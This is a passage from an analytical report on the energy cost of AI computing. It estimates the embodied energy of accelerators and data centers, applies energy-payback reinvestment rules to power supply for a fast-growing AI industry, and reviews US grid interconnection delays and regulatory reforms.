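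Each kilogram of emissions therefore corresponds to about 1.1 kWh, rather than the 2.1 kWh from the simple division. Adding a third for missing inputs raises the figure to about 1.5 kWh. The conversion is still approximate, partly because the memory and processor often come from countries with different grids.

### Estimates for accelerators

*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) checks NVIDIA's figure with a separate model. The model multiplies the area of the processor and memory chips by typical emissions per square centimeter, then adds a fixed amount for the rest of the card. This gives 225 kg of emissions for an H100, compared with NVIDIA's 164 kg.

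They estimate 176 kg for memory, while NVIDIA estimates 68 kg. This difference is larger than the gap between the two totals because their estimates for the processor and the rest of the card are lower than NVIDIA's. Their memory estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that memory chips hold no more data per square centimeter than the 2015 to 2021 average. Their estimate of 16 kg for the processor is probably too low, because it uses data from an older and simpler manufacturing process. NVIDIA estimates about 42 kg for the processor, which converts to between 46 and 88 kWh. That agrees well with the 44 to 93 kWh per chip calculated from TSMC's energy use per layer.

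Newer accelerators take more energy to make. NVIDIA reports manufacturing emissions of 2,274 kg of CO2 equivalent for a board with eight B200s, the H100's successor. That is 284 kg per GPU, 73 percent more than for the H100, largely because each B200 carries more than twice as much memory. The B200 also draws up to 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. It calculates much faster, however, and NVIDIA estimates that manufacturing emissions per calculation fell by 24 percent.

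Accelerators account for a surprisingly small share of manufacturing emissions. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers 1,456 H100s in Jean Zay, a French supercomputer. Each server holds four H100s, which together account for 656 kg of CO2e, while the rest of the server accounts for 1,400 kg. With storage, cooling and power equipment included, the system comes to 2,169 metric tons, or 1,490 kg per H100, of which the H100 itself accounts for 11 percent.

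### Servers, networks and buildings

Without the cooling and power equipment, Jean Zay's total is about 890 kg per H100. *Green500* (2026) gives a higher figure for a research cluster called Kuma. Kuma's servers, network, storage and spare parts come to 387 metric tons for 320 H100s, or 1,210 kg each. Research computers may need more storage per accelerator than commercial AI data centers, so both figures could be somewhat high.

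Estimates for buildings vary much more. Jean Zay's cooling and power equipment adds about 600 kg per H100, but this excludes the building's structure, and the equipment figures date from 2020. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) uses 1,829 metric tons for building a one-megawatt data center. An H100 needs 1,750 watts of site power, including its share of servers and cooling, so its share of such a building would be 3,200 kg.

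Google's data fall in between. Schneider and colleagues assign 218 kg of construction emissions to each TPU v5p, one of Google's more powerful accelerators. They spread the emissions over 20 years and count only the six years the chip is in use, so the full amount is about 730 kg. Scaled up to an H100's average power use, that would be about 1,280 kg.

Converting these amounts at 1.5 kWh per kilogram probably overstates the energy in the structure itself. Steel and cement works burn a lot of coal, which releases about 3 kWh of heat per kilogram of carbon dioxide, equivalent to only 1 kWh of electricity. Making cement also releases carbon dioxide from the limestone, which adds to emissions without adding to energy use.

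### Google's measurements

Schneider and colleagues provide the best comparison of manufacturing and operation because they measured how much electricity the hardware used. They recorded the power drawn by Google's TPU servers every five minutes over a representative month, then projected it over six years. Most other studies assume that accelerators run at or near maximum power, which for TPUs is two to six times the actual average.

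A TPU v5p accounts for 1,101 kg of emissions from manufacturing, transport and its six-year share of the data center building. Running it for six years emits 11,532 kg. At 0.366 kg per kWh, the average carbon intensity of the grids Google uses, that corresponds to 31,500 kWh, or 5,250 kWh a year. Manufacturing, transport and construction make up about 9 percent of the total emissions.

Including the whole building raises the footprint to about 1,610 kg, equivalent to between 1,800 and 3,400 kWh. A TPU v5p would use that much electricity in four to eight months. Including racks and network equipment would lengthen the period somewhat.

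### Electricity use in chip factories

The energy use of chip factories sets an upper limit on part of these estimates. TSMC used 31 TWh of energy in 2025, 93 percent of it purchased electricity. This total covers phone, computer and car chips as well as AI accelerators. AI-focused data centers used 155 TWh of electricity that year, so even if TSMC had made only AI chips, its factories would have used a fifth as much energy as those data centers.

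The actual share was much smaller. Morand and colleagues estimate that making the AI accelerators NVIDIA sold in the year to September 2024 emitted about 700,000 metric tons of greenhouse gases. That corresponds to 0.8 to 1.5 TWh, including the memory.

Chipmaking uses a much larger share of electricity in Taiwan than it does worldwide. Data Center Dynamics' *TSMC could account for 24% of Taiwan's electricity consumption by 2030* reports S&P Global's estimate that TSMC uses 8 percent of the island's electricity. Digital Citizen's *Taiwan's Proposed Energy Law Could Force TSMC to Build More Power* gives around 9 percent for 2024, but it bases that share on 25.55 TWh, which matches TSMC's worldwide electricity use, so the correct share was slightly lower.

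S&P Global's forecast that TSMC will use 24 percent of Taiwan's electricity by 2030 looks too high. TrendForce's *AI Demand Drives Semiconductor Electricity Consumption to Double Over Ten Years* (2026) reports that Taiwan's state power company expects the island's whole chip industry to use 52 TWh in 2026 and 110 TWh in 2035. Steady growth between those years would put the industry at about 73 TWh in 2030, slightly less than TSMC alone would need to reach 24 percent. Even so, an increase of 58 TWh in nine years is a lot for an island that uses less than 300 TWh a year.

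### One accelerator from start to finish

An H100 draws 700 watts at full power. Chips use about 40 percent of the power in an AI data center, so the site needs 1,750 watts for each H100. Over a year, that would come to 15.3 megawatt-hours (MWh, a thousand kWh) at full power, or 9.2 MWh at an average of 60 percent of full power. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) assumes that chips use 48 percent of site power. Using that figure would add less than a month to the results below.

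The table combines these figures with the footprints above. The low case uses Jean Zay's emissions and assumes the hardware runs at full power. The central case uses Kuma's servers and Google's buildings. The high case uses the most carbon-intensive building and treats all emissions as if they came from electricity, which allows for inputs the studies missed.

| Per H100 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
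| Servers, network and storage | 890 kg | 1,210 kg | 1,210 kg |
| Building, cooling and power equipment | 600 kg | 1,280 kg | 3,200 kg |
| Electricity equivalent of each kg | 1.1 kWh | 1.5 kWh | 2.1 kWh |
| Embodied energy | 1.6 MWh | 3.7 MWh | 9.3 MWh |
| Running energy per year | 15.3 MWh | 9.2 MWh | 9.2 MWh |
| Operation that uses as much energy | 6 weeks | 5 months | 12 months |

In the central case, building AI computing capacity takes 40% as much energy as running it for a year, with a range of 10% to 100%. Making an H100 and its memory takes as much energy as four days to three weeks of operation, so even a large error in the chip estimates would change the result less than the choice of building does.

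### Short lifetimes

Embodied energy would matter more if owners replaced their chips often. People in the industry told ADEME that accelerators last two to four years. Falk and colleagues assume three years, and Schneider and colleagues assume six.

In the central case, making the servers, network and storage takes about 1.8 MWh per H100. That is 7 percent of the energy used to run them for three years, or 3 percent over six years. The building stays in use when the owner replaces the servers. Spread over 20 years, the energy used to construct it adds another 1 percent.

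If the owner scrapped everything after three years, including the building, the embodied energy would equal 14 percent of the running energy in the central case and 34 percent in the high case. Over six years, these percentages would be half as large. Operation therefore uses most of the energy over any realistic lifetime.

Manufacturers use the embodied energy before the data center does any work, so its timing matters more when the industry is growing quickly. A data center with an average load of 1 GW takes about 3.5 TWh to build (the range is roughly 1 to 9 TWh) and then uses 8.76 TWh a year. Building it takes far more energy than building a gas plant to power it, but probably less than building enough solar panels to power it.

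## How fast AI's power supply could grow on its own energy

The imaginary wind farms have an energy payback time of two years, so they couldn't double every year on their own energy. A rule gives the fastest growth a power industry can sustain without outside energy, and the share of its output that slower growth would use.

With current solar panels, an AI industry that doubled every year and ran entirely on its own power would have about a quarter of that power left for computing. This constraint has little effect today because AI companies buy panels, turbines and chips from factories that run on the rest of the world's energy.

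### The reinvestment rule

Suppose a fleet of power plants produces 100 TWh a year and grows by 10 percent a year. Its owners have to add plants that produce 10 TWh a year. If the energy payback time is two years, those additions take 20 TWh to build, or 20 percent of the fleet's output. The general rule is

f = gT

where f is the reinvestment share (the fraction of a power industry's yearly output needed to build its next year's additions), g is the growth rate and T is the payback time in years. When gT reaches 1, building new plants consumes the whole output, so 1/T is the fastest the industry can grow without outside energy. Dale, Barnhart and Benson, in *Can we ‘afford’ storage?*, credit the rule to D. P. Grimmer, who published it in 1981.

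The payback time depends on a plant's lifetime as well as its EROI. If builders spend all the energy before the plant starts, and count input and output in the same units, then

T = lifetime / EROI

A plant that lasts 30 years and has an EROI of 10 takes three years to return the energy invested in it. A plant with the same EROI that lasts 15 years takes 18 months, so a fleet of them can grow twice as fast, although both types return the same total energy per unit invested. *Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners* adds a doubling time to the usual measures for this reason. Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010) likewise found that the energy payback of a growing fleet differs substantially from that of a single plant.

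How g is measured matters when growth is fast. In the calculations for AI below, g is a continuous rate, like continuously compounded interest. A fleet that doubles every year has a g of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) rather than 1, because plants added early in the year help power the building of later ones. The shortest doubling time a fleet can sustain on its own energy is 0.69 × T, or about eight months if T is one year. This assumes that plants start running as soon as builders have spent the energy on them, so real construction times make the shortest doubling time longer.

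The simple rule also leaves out plants that wear out. If every plant lasts N years, the full version is

f = gT / (1 − e^(−gN))

With no growth, the reinvestment share is T/N, or 1/EROI, the same share that the net energy curve gives. For plants with a three-year energy payback and a 30-year life, the share is 10 percent at zero growth, 13 percent when g is 0.02 and 32 percent when g is 0.1. When g is higher than that, replacements add little to the share, because few plants in a fast-growing fleet are old.

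### Solar's energy debt

Solar power is a test of the rule because it grew quickly while panels still took years to generate the energy used to make them. *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (Golden, 2013) describes a study by Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University, who compared the electricity from all the world's panels with the energy used to make and install new ones. The industry had consumed more energy than it produced since 2000. Around 2008 it consumed 75 percent more, a reinvestment share of 175 percent. Dale and Benson concluded that it probably began producing more than it consumed in 2012.

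Technologies varied widely around the average. *Can we afford storage?* (Carbajales-Dale, Barnhart and Benson, 2014) gives the payback times and growth rates below for 2012. Multiplying the two gives the reinvestment share.

| Technology in 2012 | Payback time (years) | Yearly growth | Reinvestment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 0.34 | 19% | 6% |
| Offshore wind | 0.44 | 33% | 15% |
| Ribbon silicon solar | 1.34 | 21% | 28% |
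| Cadmium telluride solar | 0.85 | 81% | 69% |
| Multicrystalline silicon solar | 1.46 | 54% | 79% |
| Copper indium gallium selenide solar | 1.05 | 114% | 120% |
| Single-crystal silicon solar | 2.03 | 65% | 132% |

Cadmium telluride panels took less time than ribbon silicon panels to generate the energy used to make them. But making new cadmium telluride panels used more than twice as large a share of the existing panels' output, because their makers were expanding almost four times as fast.

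An industry that moves into yearly energy surplus still has to make up for its earlier deficits. Dale and Benson expected solar to do so between 2015 and 2020. *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016) combined 40 life-cycle studies with installation history and put this cumulative break-even at about 2011 in its more realistic scenario, with a full range of 1997 to 2018. That central date and Dale and Benson's central date for the first yearly surplus can't both be right, because an industry can't make up its deficits before it starts to run a surplus. But both teams expected solar to have made up its deficits by 2020.

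Solar power got out of its energy deficit mainly because panels took less energy to make. Louwen and colleagues found that the energy payback time fell from around five years in 1992 to about one year, and that each doubling of installed capacity cut the energy needed per panel by 12 or 13 percent. They cite an earlier analysis that held the payback time constant and concluded that single-crystal panels shouldn't grow by more than about 7 percent a year, but solar capacity grew by 45 percent a year between 1975 and 2015. Applying the rule to any young technology with a fixed payback time will probably also underestimate how fast it can grow.

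Dale and Benson also thought solar might supply 10 percent of the world's electricity by 2020 if growth continued. Making new panels would then take 9 percent of world electricity at the 2013 payback time, but less than 2 percent if panels kept improving. Solar grew more slowly, reaching 6.8 percent in 2024, according to the *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) by Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute.

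According to the same survey, installers added 602 GW of panels in 2024, which would produce about 680 TWh a year at that year's average output per watt. If the payback time was one year, making the panels took 680 TWh, a reinvestment share of 32 percent of solar output, or 2.2 percent of world electricity. With a payback time of 0.6 years, the figures are 19 percent and 1.3 percent. So the solar industry now leaves most of its output for other uses, even while growing by a third in a year.

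### The payback time of new panels

The July 2026 edition of *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the energy payback time at about one year, depending on location. *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (Smith, Sekar and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.6 years for a large solar farm in Kansas with imported panels, 0.5 years in Phoenix, and up to 1.2 years in Seattle.

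These estimates count electricity as its primary-energy equivalent, so they need adjusting before they apply to a fleet that powers its own factories. Smith and colleagues count each unit of solar electricity in Kansas as replacing about three units of fuel. Without that conversion, the payback time is about 1.9 years, which would be the right figure if the fleet had to replace each unit of fuel in its supply chain with one unit of its own electricity.

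That is too pessimistic, because much of the fuel goes to power stations that supply the panel factories. A solar farm could supply those factories directly and avoid the power stations' losses. If two-thirds of the energy reaching the factories is electricity and the rest is heat, as it was for the older panels that Weißbach and colleagues studied, the payback time is about 0.8 years.

The Kansas estimate also subtracts energy that recycling will save when the panels retire in 30 years, but that saving does not help someone building panels now. One year is therefore a reasonable and slightly cautious payback time for a large solar farm in a fairly sunny place, and the AI calculations below use it unless otherwise noted.

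### Energy cannibalism and the energy trap

*Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology* (Pearce, 2008) calculated that nuclear output would have to grow by 10.5 percent a year from 2010 to 2050 to replace fossil fuels and meet new demand. Existing reactors would then have to supply energy for building new ones, which Pearce called a "cannibalistic effect". Analysts now use the term "energy cannibalism" for any power industry that consumes its own output to grow.

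Pearce's main concern was emissions. A low-carbon industry built using coal and gas can, if it expands fast enough, add to emissions for years before it reduces them. In *Towards Real Energy Economics* (2010), Kenny, Law and Pearce compared such growth to a Ponzi scheme, in which each round of investors depends on the next.

For nuclear energy, the effect looks small. At 10.5 percent growth, reactors would consume their whole output only if they took almost ten years to generate the energy invested in them. Weißbach and colleagues estimate that a reactor generates the energy used in its construction in about two months, which means reinvesting less than 2 percent of output. Fuel takes more energy than construction, but the amount depends heavily on the enrichment technology. Pearce notes that the United States was then enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, which takes 2,400 to 3,000 kWh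 per standard unit of enrichment, while centrifuges take 40 to 100 kWh.

The physicist Tom Murphy (not the Murphy who led the EROI review) described a related problem in *The Energy Trap* (2011), an essay on his blog Do the Math. He imagined a society whose fossil fuel supply falls from 100 units one year to 98 the next. To fill the gap, it builds plants that last 40 years and have an EROI of 10, so they take four years to produce as much energy as was used to build them. Replacing 2 units of yearly supply takes 8 units up front, which leaves people with 92 units to use instead of 98. The society has to keep building for seven years before its accumulated losses become smaller than if it had done nothing.

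A slower start spreads the energy shortfall over more time but doesn't remove it. When Tom Murphy assumed a ten-year ramp-up, the energy available for use fell by more than 14 percent before it recovered. Politicians could give voters immediate relief at any point by canceling the program, and he doubted they would resist.

The trap occurs only if the payback time is longer than a year. If it is exactly one year, replacing 2 lost units of supply takes 2 units of energy, so the society has 98 units left whether or not it replaces them. Tom Murphy assumed a payback time of three or four years for solar, which was already high for 2011 by the estimates of Carbajales-Dale and colleagues. Today's panels have a payback time of about one year, so building them would barely deepen the decline he described.

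### Why gas plants mostly escape the rule

Gas plants avoid the energy trap of having to give up energy in advance, because most of the energy they require goes into producing fuel as they run. Tom Murphy illustrates this with a fuel that has an EROI of only 5. To fill a gap of 2 units, producers extract 2.5 units and use 0.5 of them in the process, all in the same year.

For a plant that has both kinds of cost, the reinvestment rule becomes

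f = φ + gT

where φ is the share of output that fuel supply takes and T covers construction alone. Supplying a combined-cycle plant takes about a seventh of the electricity its gas could produce, so φ is about 0.14. The nine days that Weißbach and colleagues' reference plant needs to repay its construction energy make T about 0.025 years. A gas fleet that doubled every year would spend 14 percent of its output on fuel supply and less than 2 percent on new plants.

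Solar leaves more of its output for immediate use than gas does only when growth is slow. If solar has an energy payback time of one year, the two are equal at growth of about 16 percent a year. AI's electricity use is growing by 50 percent a year or more, so at that rate gas leaves more energy for immediate use.

The nine-day payback time covers only the power plant. A gas fleet that outgrew the existing wells and pipelines would also need new ones, and building them would take some energy up front. Still, a gas fleet that doubled every year would use half its output on fuel supply and growth combined only if the payback time for construction rose about twentyfold, to half a year.

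### The energy cost of storage

A solar fleet that supplied data centers by itself would also need storage. Carbajales-Dale and colleagues asked how much storage the wind and solar industries could build, on top of their new capacity, before they ran a deficit. They assumed the least convenient pattern, in which all the energy for a period arrives in one block at full power and storage then spreads it evenly. Each watt of capacity then needs

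storage = hours × k(1 − k)

where k is the capacity factor. At their average solar capacity factor of 11.5 percent, one day takes about 2.4 watt-hours of storage per watt of panels.

They estimated that making a battery takes 0.153 kWh per watt-hour of capacity, compared with 0.026 kWh for storage that pumps water uphill or compresses air. On these figures, most kinds of solar panel could support about 24 hours of mixed storage, but single-crystal silicon could support none because it already had an energy deficit. Onshore wind could support 14 days of battery storage, or 82 days of pumped water and compressed air.

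Their method is easy to repeat with newer panels:

affordable storage = (yearly output / g − energy to make the panels) / energy to make the storage

In 2012, a watt of multicrystalline panels produced 1 kWh a year and took 1.46 kWh to make, and the fleet was growing by 54 percent a year. At that growth rate, the fleet's own energy could support about 2.6 watt-hours of batteries per watt of panels, or roughly one day of storage. If a watt of panels now takes 1 kWh to make, and the fleet grows by the 27 percent a year that Fraunhofer ISE reports for 2014 to 2024, it could support 18 watt-hours per watt, or about a week. If it grows by 36 percent, as it did in 2024, the figure is just under five days. Much of the improvement since 2012 comes from slower growth.

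The battery figure in this calculation is more than a decade old and covers several chemistries, including lead-acid. If current batteries take half as much energy to make, solar could supply the energy to build about two weeks of storage and still grow at 27 percent.

For a fast-growing fleet, the effect on payback time matters more. At the old figure, one day of batteries raises it from 1 year to 1.37, or to about 1.5 if charging and discharging lose a tenth of the output. Three days would raise it to about 2.4 years and limit growth to around 50 percent a year. Wind farms, gas plants, a grid connection, or data centers that cut their load when the sun isn't shining would reduce the need for storage.

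### An AI fleet that lives on its own power

The same accounting can include the data centers. If an AI industry gets no energy from outside, its own power plants must supply the factories that make its panels, chips and buildings. If the plants produce energy P a year, building more plants takes gTP of it. The rest runs existing computers and makes new ones.

Let U be the electricity the computers use in a year, and C the energy it takes to make them, measured in years of their own use. If computers last L years on average, the owners have to make enough each year to cover growth and replace a fraction 1/L of the existing ones. The balance is

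P − gTP = U + C(g + 1/L)U

and the share of output left for computing, u = U/P, is

u = (1 − gT) / (1 + C(g + 1/L))

With T = 1, C = 0.1 and L = 5, computing gets 67 percent of the output when g is 0.3 (growth of 35 percent a year). When the fleet doubles every year, computing gets 28 percent.

For AI data centers, the low end of the range for C is 0.1 and the central estimate is 0.4. The table shows results calculated from the formula, not published estimates, for different values of C and the payback time, with L fixed at five years. The gas case also includes the energy used to supply the fuel.

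| Power supply | C | Growth of 35% a year | Growth of 50% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, T = 1 | 0.1 | 67% | 56% | 28% |
| Solar, T = 1 | 0.4 | 58% | 48% | 23% |
| Solar, T = 1 | 1.0 | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| Solar, T = 0.6 | 0.4 | 68% | 61% | 43% |
| Solar with a day of batteries, T = 1.5 | 0.4 | 46% | 32% | deficit |
| Combined-cycle gas | 0.4 | 71% | 68% | 62% |

The power plants' payback time matters more than the energy needed to make the computers. In the doubling case, cutting T from 1 year to 0.6 nearly doubles the share left for computing, while cutting C from 0.4 to 0.1 raises it by only five percentage points. Chip lifetime matters even less. Replacing chips every three years instead of five lowers the share by one percentage point, because most computers in a fleet that doubles every year are less than two years old.

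Only the energy payback time sets a ceiling on growth. A solar fleet with a day of batteries can't quite double every year on its own energy, because construction would take 1.04 times its output (gT = 1.04). Below the ceiling, reinvestment lowers the amount of computing but not its growth rate. For example, a fleet that doubles every year and leaves 28 percent of its output for computing also doubles its computing every year. It stays about 1.8 years behind a fleet that grows as fast but uses none of its own output for construction.

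Owners of such a fleet would face the same temptation as the voters in the energy trap. If they stopped expanding, the share of output available for computing would rise from 28 to 98 percent, about three and a half times as much. A fleet that kept doubling would match that computing power in just under two years, and its total computing since the decision would overtake that of the fleet that stopped after a little over three. A company in a close race over the next year might therefore stop building, while one planning five years ahead would not. The calculation assumes that the company already has enough chips to use the extra power, which is unlikely if it has planned to keep growing.

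### Energy from outside the fleet

In practice, AI companies have no reason to power the factories that make their energy equipment. China made about 86 percent of the world's solar modules in 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE, so most of the energy used to make a panel on an American solar farm came from Chinese power stations and furnaces. The solar industry as a whole also used more energy than it produced for more than a decade. Other energy sources covered the difference, and few people noticed because solar was a small part of the world's energy supply.

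AI is now in a similar position. Its chips could draw 30 GW at the end of 2025. With a one-year energy payback, building enough solar power to double that would take 263 TWh, or 0.8 percent of the world's annual electricity generation. The data centers, at a C of 0.4, would take another 105 TWh, bringing the total to 1.2 percent.

The amount grows with every doubling. World generation averages about 3,600 GW, about 120 times AI's 30 GW, so AI's power supply would match today's world generation after about seven doublings. The table shows this growth with T at one year, C at 0.4 and, for comparison, world generation held at its present level.

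| Doublings | AI's average power | AI's use as a share of today's generation | Energy to build the next doubling, on the same basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 GW | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 120 GW | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 480 GW | 13% | 19% |
| 5 | 960 GW | 26% | 37% |
| 6 | 1,920 GW | 53% | 74% |
| 7 | 3,840 GW | 106% | 148% |

For the first few doublings, the energy for construction adds modestly to world demand. By the fifth doubling, construction would need more than a third of the world's current generation each year, so either other users would have to give up a great deal or AI would have to grow more slowly. From then on, the industry would increasingly depend on its own output, and the shares calculated for a self-supplied fleet would start to apply. Starting from 30 GW, the fifth doubling would come after five years if capacity doubled every year, and after eight to nine years if it grew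 50 percent a year.

Two things would probably delay it. Factories can burn coal and gas for heat, so the outside energy supply is larger than electricity alone. Panels should also keep taking less energy to make. Powering the seventh doubling entirely with solar would take about 16 times the solar output of 2024, or four doublings of that industry. At the rate Louwen and colleagues measured, four doublings would reduce the payback time by about 40 percent. That rate may not last, because makers had already cut the silicon in each watt of panel to about 2 grams by 2024 and have less left to remove.

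The pace of construction becomes demanding much sooner than the energy it requires. The IEA expects world electricity consumption to grow by about 1,050 TWh a year between 2025 and 2027. To double again, an AI industry averaging 120 GW would need that much new supply. It would reach 120 GW after two doublings, when the energy for construction would still be less than 5 percent of world generation.

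## How long it takes to build and connect power

A company can build a large data center in one to two years, and it wants power as soon as the building is ready. The median American power plant that opened in 2025 took five years to go from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation, according to Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026).

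Delays in building and connecting power plants come from the procedures of grid operators and governments and from the limited output of equipment factories. A plant's EROI affects none of these. Reactors have the highest estimated EROI but take the longest to build, while simple-cycle gas turbines have the lowest and are among the quickest.

### From an application to a working power plant

A developer who wants to build a power plant applies to connect it through the grid operator, which balances supply and demand on a region's high-voltage network. The application puts the plant in the interconnection queue. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, covers an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina. ERCOT runs the grid that supplies 90 percent of Texas's electricity.

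The operator's engineers then carry out a system impact study, in which they add the plant to a computer model of the grid and simulate power flows at peak demand. If a line or transformer would overload, someone has to install new or larger equipment, which engineers call a network upgrade. The operator estimates the cost and the developer decides whether to continue. Almost 40 percent of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026).

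If the developer continues, the operator works out how to physically connect the plant and gives a second quote. The two sides then sign an interconnection agreement, and the utility starts building the upgrades.

Developers also need land-use and environmental permits from federal, state and local authorities. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) notes that they generally need all of these permits before they start building, but can start without an approved grid connection. Federal environmental reviews can take years, and local zoning is among the most common reasons that energy projects fail. Anthropic wants faster approvals for its own data centers, but it takes these findings from outside research.

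Many of the steps overlap, so the total wait depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. Suppose a data center takes two years to build and needs a transformer that takes three years to arrive. The site opens after three years if the developer orders the transformer on the first day, but after five if the developer first waits for a two-year study to determine its size.

### How long power plants wait

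Works in Progress reports that the median American power plant waited less than 20 months to connect to the grid in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. It also reports that the median developer who signed an interconnection agreement in 2023 had applied 34 months earlier, so the studies required before signing took longer than the whole process did in 2005.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks these waits in an annual survey called *Queued Up*. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the 2026 edition, the median time from application to agreement was well over three years in 2025, and the median time to commercial operation was more than five. Interconnection.fyi, the data company that works with the laboratory on the survey, reports in *Queues Are Healing* (2026) that the median was 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years.

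These medians reflect past conditions. A plant that opened in early 2026 after 4.8 years in the queue applied in 2021, before the main federal reform of the study process. The medians also leave out every project that developers withdrew. A developer who applies now could wait much less or much longer, and nobody will have the figures to show which until about 2031.

The size of the queue is an even poorer guide. It peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 and fell to 2,061 GW by the end of 2025. S&P Global (2026) counted 1,740 GW in June 2026. Most of the drop came from developers withdrawing projects, which totaled more than 750 GW in 2025. Some withdrew because federal tax credits for renewables were ending early.

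PJM's queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, largely because PJM stopped taking new requests in 2022 while it worked through its backlog. When the queue reopened, 715 projects totaling more than 200 GW qualified for the first round of studies, according to S&P Global.

Signed agreements and construction are better evidence that the process is speeding up. Grid operators in California, Texas and much of the central United States each signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025, with more than 30 GW each in California and Texas. Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* found 95 GW of plants under construction that could open in 2026, nearly double the capacity added in 2025.

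### Why the queues grew

Seel explains in *Queued Up* (2025) that the current process for studying grid connection requests dates from 2003 and suited a grid with fewer, larger power plants. Operators took applications in the order they arrived and charged very little for them. Developers could learn the cost of connecting at a site only by applying, so many applied for several sites and planned to build at one. Others applied before they had a customer.

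By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75 percent of the capacity they had asked to connect to the grid between 2000 and 2020, and 13 percent was operating. More than 40 percent of projects drop out even after signing an interconnection agreement.

When a project leaves the queue, engineers may have to redo their studies of the projects behind it. Suppose a line has room for another 200 MW. A 200 MW solar farm is first in the queue and takes the spare room. A wind farm is second, and the operator finds that it needs a $50 million upgrade. A battery project is third, and engineers study it assuming that the wind farm's developer will pay for the upgrade. If the solar farm's developer withdraws, the wind farm can use the spare room, so nobody builds the upgrade and engineers have to study the battery again. The new quote may be high enough that the battery's developer withdraws too.

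Works in Progress describes a 242 MW wind project that was already running when a restudy raised its upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million. Unpredictable costs and long waits give developers more reason to file spare applications, which lengthen the queue further.

Most operators now study projects in groups, called clusters. If ten projects share a $100 million upgrade, each pays $10 million. If two withdraw, the other eight pay $12.5 million each, and engineers may not need to repeat the whole study. Operators also ask for larger deposits and proof that the developer controls the land. Works in Progress argues that these changes don't fix the main fault, which is that valuable projects wait behind unimportant ones. It proposes that developers bid for places in a faster study. A bid would show how much a developer expects to gain from an early connection, which an operator can't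 easily judge from an application form.

Texas has a different solution called "connect and manage", in which ERCOT lets a plant start before the upgrades are complete if the plant agrees to cut its output when lines are full. Works in Progress credits this rule for much of ERCOT's speed. Other American operators offer something similar, but full service accounts for 87 percent of the capacity requested, because only plants with full service can collect payments for being available at peak times.

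### Requests from data centers

The five-year median covers power plants and storage. A data center is a customer, so it usually applies to the local utility for service, and the rules vary by region. PJM has no queue for large users. Utilities tell PJM how much new demand they expect, and PJM adds it to its forecast. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026), utilities now must ask customers whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere. Demand in the first years of the forecast also needs a firm commitment, such as a contract for service.

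How long a data center waits for power depends partly on the queue of power plants waiting to connect, because utilities generally don't connect customers they can't reliably serve. In 2025, PJM failed to buy enough future generating capacity to cover its projected demand. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a PJM forecast that peak demand will rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and that data centers will account for 30 GW of the increase. The utility AES Ohio expects new demand to nearly triple its peak by 2032.

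Network upgrades can also delay a data center. Under PJM's rules in 2025, a large data center that wanted full service would probably have had to wait for every upgrade it needed, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains. Kathryn Burke, who works on power projects at the insurance firm Marsh, told Osmonbekov that she expects 50 to 60 percent of American data center projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedule their owners hope for.

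Speculation is even more obvious in large users' requests to connect to the grid than in power plants' requests. Data centers seeking to connect in Texas totaled 143.5 GW in October 2025. By June 2026 the state's queue for large users had reached 438 GW, almost 90 percent of it data centers, as Walton reports in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (2026). By August the queue was about 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand ERCOT has ever served.

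In Texas alone, data centers had requested about 13 times the roughly 30 GW that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need. Most of these projects can't be real. According to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026), ERCOT's forecasts imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production within six years, but ERCOT says the forecasts are wrong because it has received so many data center requests. The excess requests also hurt the real projects, because planners can't tell which projects to build power lines for.

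### What regulators have changed

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission in the United States, while states have traditionally overseen how customers connect to the grid. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting large electricity users. FERC instead sent separate orders to six regional grid operators on June 18, 2026, telling each to justify its existing rules or propose better ones.

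*FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026) describes orders covering new customers that connect to high-voltage lines and have a peak demand of at least 50 MW. FERC suggests studies lasting 60 to 90 days and deposits that grow as a project advances. Customers would also commit to a minimum payment for upgrades, so that other users don't pay for a line to a data center that never opens. Wilson and Li expect the orders to shorten queues in the long term but to have little immediate effect.

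PJM's experience shows that such changes can be slow. On October 9, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, which would have let PJM cut power to large users that hadn't brought matching new generation. Howland reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026) that FERC found the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory.

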